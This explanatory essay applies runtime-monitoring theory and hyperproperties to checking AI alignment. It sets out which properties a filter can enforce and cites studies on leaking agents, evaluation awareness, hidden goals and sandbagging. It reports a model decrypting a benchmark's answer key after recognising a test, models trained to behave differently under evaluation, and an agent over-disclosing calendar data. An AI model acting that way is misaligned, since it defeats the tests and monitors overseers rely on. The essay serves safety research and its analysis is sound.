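Lawyers have long argued over when to define things exactly. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, while a court does it for a standard afterwards, for the case in front of it. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and predict.

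It follows that rules suit situations that come up often. Let *D* be the extra cost of writing a rule, *s* the saving each time someone applies it, and *e* the average cost per case of any additional mistakes it causes. Over *n* cases, the rule is the better choice when

*n* × (*s* − *e*) > *D*

Suppose a precise policy costs $200,000 to write and saves $5 of a reviewer's time per case, but it makes cruder decisions than the reviewer would, and the mistakes cost $1 per case. The policy pays for itself after 50,000 cases, which a large AI company might handle in minutes. If the mistakes cost $6 per case, it never pays for itself. GitHub's token format is checked in a huge number of cases, and the cost of mistakes per case is close to zero. Dual-use biology also involves a large number of cases, but one mistake could be catastrophic.

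A bank might let its AI agent pay only people whom the customer has paid before. This rule is easy to check and would stop most thieves. It would also block the first payment to a new plumber, and it would miss an injected instruction to pay a regular supplier twice. An employee who applied the standard "make only payments the customer would want" could get all of these right, but checking each payment would cost much more.

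Kaplow warns against assuming that rules have to be crude. The bank could add exceptions for small sums and a check for duplicate invoices, and with enough of these its rule might be as accurate as the employee. Standards produce mistakes too, because people apply them inconsistently, as the reviewers did when they disagreed about hateful tweets. But Kaplow's comparison leaves out opponents who read the rule, such as a thief who could exploit the exceptions by stealing small sums.

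Many developers combine rules and standards by applying a rule to routine actions and asking a person about the rest. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's browser has a "Watch mode" in which the user must confirm payments and messages. The user can apply a standard because she usually knows whether she intended the payment or message. But Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue". Someone who approves forty harmless requests a day will probably approve the next one without reading it.

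## Which alignment properties can a filter check?

A bank can check the rule "pay only people the customer has paid before" one payment at a time. But no single payment or conversation can show whether an AI agent obeys the rule "behave the same whether or not anyone is watching." Security researchers explained this difference before language models existed.

### What a monitor can stop

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a program can enforce if it can watch another program run and stop it before any step. Firewalls work this way, and so does a filter that checks a model's answer after every token. Such a monitor has information only about what has happened so far in the current run, not about later steps or what the program would have done in a different run.

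Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold:

1. Each run passes or fails on its own, whatever happens in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing later can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

The rule that a program must never send a message after reading a file meets all three. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the program reads a file. If the program tries to send a message while the bit is 1, the monitor stops it.

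A rule that every paying customer must eventually get the service fails the third condition. However long a customer has waited, the seller might still deliver, so a monitor can never conclude that the seller has broken the rule. It can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but the seller can still fail to deliver by doing nothing. If the rule sets a deadline in seconds, a monitor can detect a breach but can't prevent it, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues later added this limit to the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

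Filters on AI systems have the same limit. A filter that stops a model from giving a harmful answer still can't make the model give a good one.

### Rules that compare runs

Other rules fail the first condition because whether one run is acceptable depends on the others. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a theory of these rules in *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary property sorts individual runs into allowed and forbidden ones, while a hyperproperty sorts whole systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs. "The average response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, since a ten-second delay is acceptable if most other replies are fast.

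The main example from security is noninterference, which requires that the actions of high-clearance users never affect what low-clearance users observe. If a public web page shows the number 7, nobody can tell from the 7 alone whether it depends on a secret. An investigator has to change the secret, keep everything else the same, and check whether the number changes.

Filters can even cause violations of such rules. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that randomly outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Removing every run except those that output the secret bit makes the system break the rule. A filter also removes runs. Suppose a filter makes a company's chatbot refuse to discuss a secret takeover target. An outsider who asks about ten companies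 and gets one refusal has learned the target's name.

For alignment, the corresponding rule compares two runs of a model on the same task that differ only in whether the model believes someone is observing it. The model should behave the same in both runs in every respect that matters. A careful, honest answer is consistent with this rule if the model would give it in both runs. If it wouldn't, the violation consists of that answer together with what the model would do in the other run. Clarkson and Schneider didn't write about language models. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, classifies evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise tests) as a property of this kind, but ran experiments only on other properties and says that evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance "remain analogies".

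### A scheduling assistant that leaks

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies both theories to AI agents. In its main example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when she is free or busy, but not why. One of her busy slots is an ordinary meeting in the first run and a confidential job interview in the second. The assistant proposes slot 10 in the first run and slot 11 in the second. Both slots are free in both runs, so each proposal is fine on its own. But if the reason for the busy slot determined the choice, the proposal leaks information about that reason.

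The rule here is that two runs with the same request and the same free and busy times must lead to the same disclosure. Any single run satisfies this rule, because it matches itself. So a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't flag any run and detects none of these leaks, whatever model or method it uses.

Pandey and colleagues then gave such cases to nine language models acting as judges. When the models checked one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked something in three, about as often as it blocked a harmless control. All nine reliably stopped an obvious violation, in which the assistant forwarded data to an outsider. When the models could read both runs together, eight caught the leak in all 30 trials and the other caught it in 17.

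Even two runs may not be enough, because a model that chooses randomly among free slots will also sometimes propose different ones. The theorem doesn't cover monitors that tolerate false alarms. Such a monitor could block every proposal once the assistant has read the reasons for busy slots, but this would stop nearly all of the assistant's useful work. Withholding the reasons would be better because, as Pandey and colleagues note, an assistant can't leak what it doesn't use when it writes its proposal. Calendars keep a meeting's title in a separate field, so a simple input filter can remove it and prevent a leak that no output filter could reliably detect.

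Xu puts a number on how much a single transcript can reveal. Suppose a monitor approves some set of transcripts, *A*. Let *P*₀(*A*) be the probability that a clean system produces a transcript in *A*, and *P*₁(*A*) the probability that a leaking one does. The monitor's balanced accuracy on the two systems is:

½ + ½ × (*P*₀(*A*) − *P*₁(*A*))

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value this difference can take across all sets of transcripts. A monitor that reads one transcript can therefore be right at most ½ + ½ × TV of the time. If leaks leave no trace, TV is 0 and every monitor performs at chance. If TV is 0.2, the best possible monitor is right 60% of the time.

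In Xu's tests, an assistant told a customer a personal detail that sometimes belonged to someone else, and nine language models tried to detect when it did. When the wrong detail was as plausible as the right one, the models performed at chance, because nothing in the text distinguished the two. When the detail was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100% but the models averaged only 60.9%. Adding one sentence about what to check raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. In these cases the text contained the information needed, but the models mostly lacked a procedure for using it.

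For the plausible details, Xu tried adding a second run. Asking the models to imagine what would have happened with another customer's data left them at 50.4%. Actually running the request again with different data and giving the models a rule for comparing the results raised the average to 90.0%. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) shows that a monitor can sometimes build its comparison run with a function that engineers supply in advance. This is much more reliable than a model's guess, but it requires an exact description of how the second run should look.

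### Seven properties

The table applies these ideas to seven things a developer might want from a model. Schneider's theory directly covers rules about permitted actions. The classifications in the lower rows extend the theory informally, and Schneider, Pandey and Xu did not prove them.

| Property | Where the deciding information lies | Can one run show a violation? | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
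| Leaks no listed secret | The output and the list | Yes, if the secret is recognisable | Change the secret and compare outputs |
| Stays within permitted actions | The record of actions and the permissions | Yes | Isolation; proof for exactly defined programs |
| Gives no specified hazardous content | The conversation and the written policy | Usually | Review of the account's history |
| Does what the user meant | The user's mind and circumstances | Sometimes, to someone who knows what the user wanted | Ask the user |
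| Reports its reasoning truthfully | The model's internal computation | Rarely | Change a suspected influence and compare; probes |
| Behaves alike when unobserved | The difference between runs | No | Paired tests; altering the model's activations |
| Pursues no hidden goal | The model's internals, and its conduct in situations that may not have arisen | Only if it acts on the goal or admits it | Probes, questioning, varied tests |

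**Secrets.** A filter can search an output for a listed password and stop the output before it is complete. It may miss a password in code, and a secret can influence an output without appearing in it. To check for this influence, a tester can change the secret and compare the outputs, but the tester has to decide which differences matter. When Xu told models to compare only the detail a customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks there but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When the models looked for any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies, because a model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

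Filters are best at checking whether an agent takes only permitted actions, provided that the developer has listed every way to perform a forbidden action. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden. The monitor also needs enough memory to track what the agent has already done. Pandey and colleagues had an agent, based on a small Qwen model, share parts of a calendar. In 22 of 60 runs, it disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to, although every step was allowed. A guard that compared each step with the task's purpose left 20 violations in another 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures left none and blocked none of the harmless control runs. It could do this because the evidence for each violation was contained in a single run.

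**Hazardous content.** A written policy lets a filter check much of this content from the text, and sets a fairly definite point at which an answer becomes a violation. Some rules also concern the order of events. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes TemporalGuard, a tool that translates each message in a conversation into true-or-false statements and checks rules about their sequence. The checking is exact, but the result can be wrong if a message is mistranslated. A developer also has to decide how much activity counts as one run, since a violation spread over twenty conversations may appear only in the account's full history.

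**What the user meant.** A user who tells an agent to clear out her old emails may not want it to delete her tax receipts, even though each deletion is a permitted action. A filter has no access to what she wants, and she may not have thought about receipts at all. It can leave the decision to her by requiring confirmation before any deletion, but it can't complete the task, because it can only stop the agent, not sort the inbox.

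**Truthful reasoning.** A model may write that the evidence convinced it when it was agreeing with the user. One transcript can't show which happened if an honest model would have written the same words. Xu tested whether a model's verdict follows the user's opinion or the facts, which is a closely related question. Monitors scored 49.6% when given only cases in which the verdict agreed with the user. They averaged 83.9% when also given a second run in which the user held the opposite opinion and a rule for comparing the two runs, but individual monitors ranged from 50% to 100%. A developer would therefore have to test the method separately for each monitor and each property. A changed verdict shows that the user's opinion mattered, and if the written reasoning never mentions that opinion, it is at least incomplete.

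**Conduct when unobserved.** A developer can't record an unobserved run, because recording is observation. But a developer can change the model's belief about being observed, either by making a test look like ordinary use or by altering the model's activations. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes on the kinds of data a program handles) to its code during evaluations but not in real use. Steering the model's activations toward "real use" reduced the habit. The researchers knew which habit to look for because they had trained the model to have it. With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance whether its behavior differs between evaluations and real use, or how.

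Making tests realistic is also difficult. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 37 models whose ability to spot tests depended largely on the tests' format. It also cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, after ordinary searching had failed, inferred that it was in an evaluation, identified it as BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 web research problems, and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded in two of 18 attempts. The evidence is mixed on whether such awareness generally changes models' behaviour. A model's activations may reveal more than its answers. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that researchers can decode a distinction between tests and real use from activations, even when that distinction has little connection to what the model writes.

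Small differences take many runs to detect. If a model takes a shortcut in 50% of runs that appear to be monitored and in 60% of runs that don't, a tester needs about 400 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual significance level. If the second figure is 51%, the tester needs about 40,000 of each kind. Xu proves that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

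A proof would cover every run at once. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* uses self-composition, which treats two copies of a system as one larger system. A rule comparing two runs then becomes an ordinary rule about one run of the pair. Engineers can use this method to verify high-level designs of industrial systems, but *SoK* calls proof impractical at present for a whole system that contains a large language model.

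**Hidden goals.** A model's goal is partly defined by what the model would do in situations that may never have come up. Suppose a model acts on a hidden goal in one conversation in a million. A tester would need about three million conversations like those in real use for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 cases every day. A model that recognises tests could avoid acting on the goal during testing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical study of evaluation, gives conditions under which testers can't detect deliberate underperformance from behaviour. It recommends that evaluators observe more or add a source of information that the model doesn't control. Activations might be such a source, and probes have already separated a model with a hidden goal from one without it when their answers had the same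 form.

### Who should make the judgement?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes checking an agent with a separate AI system, called Scientist AI, that people can trust more than the agent. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

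The guardrail wouldn't have to answer the very hard question of whether the agent had a hidden goal, because blocking every harmful action would also block those that served the goal. Judging whether an action is harmful is more manageable, and the guardrail could give a probability where a proof is impossible. But Xu's limit applies to any monitor with a single transcript, however intelligent, so Scientist AI would need account records or repeated runs to detect the leak in the scheduling example. Its developers would also have to show that Scientist AI itself had no hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues hope to ensure this through its design and training, but checking whether they had succeeded would raise the same difficulties as the last row of the table.

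Others think the model itself has to exercise good judgement. Ball and colleagues drew that conclusion from their theorems about filters, and Pandey and colleagues' results give it some practical support. Pandey and colleagues found no leaks in 80 runs when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task. Their first analysis reported one, but only because a program counted a difference in wording; the times Claude offered were identical. They write that "the model, not the monitor, carries the safety", and they regard this as a weakness because nobody can verify such good behaviour in general and the next model may not share it.

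OpenAI relies on the model's judgement in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, says models must "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. The model should instead point out what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision they have already made.

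A filter could require confirmation for every email, but deciding which emails deserve a warning takes judgement. Under the new Spec, a model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task appears to be a simulation or an evaluation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. A model that followed this instruction would have one less reason to behave differently when a task looked like a test. Mowshowitz welcomes much of the Spec, including a new section on supporting human oversight, but objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

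Writing down how a model should judge doesn't ensure that it judges that way. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". To measure how closely a model follows the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking grade the model's responses to test prompts. People checked the grading criteria against responses they had labelled themselves. Where the grades and labels differed, staff looked for a mistake in the criteria, the grader's reading of them or the human label. So even a developer that relies on a model's own judgement uses a second model to check it, and this check covers only the first model's behaviour on test prompts.

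A third approach is to combine many partial checks, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls "defense in depth". The company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment before public release. It also has a process for responding to incidents.

How much the layers add depends on how they differ. Schneider proved that several monitors used together enforce all their rules at once, but the combined rule is still one that each run passes or fails on its own. Adding more filters that check one conversation at a time therefore can't establish that a model behaves the same when unobserved, though a paired test can provide some evidence. Isolation limits the damage a model can do whatever its goals are. A developer could therefore strip unneeded secrets from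 the input, restrict the agent's actions, run paired tests before release and use probes afterwards. These measures would still leave a clear gap if a model behaved well in every test and then did harm through permitted actions, in ways that no policy specified. In that case, the developer would depend on the model's own judgement, or on a guardrail that could predict the harm.
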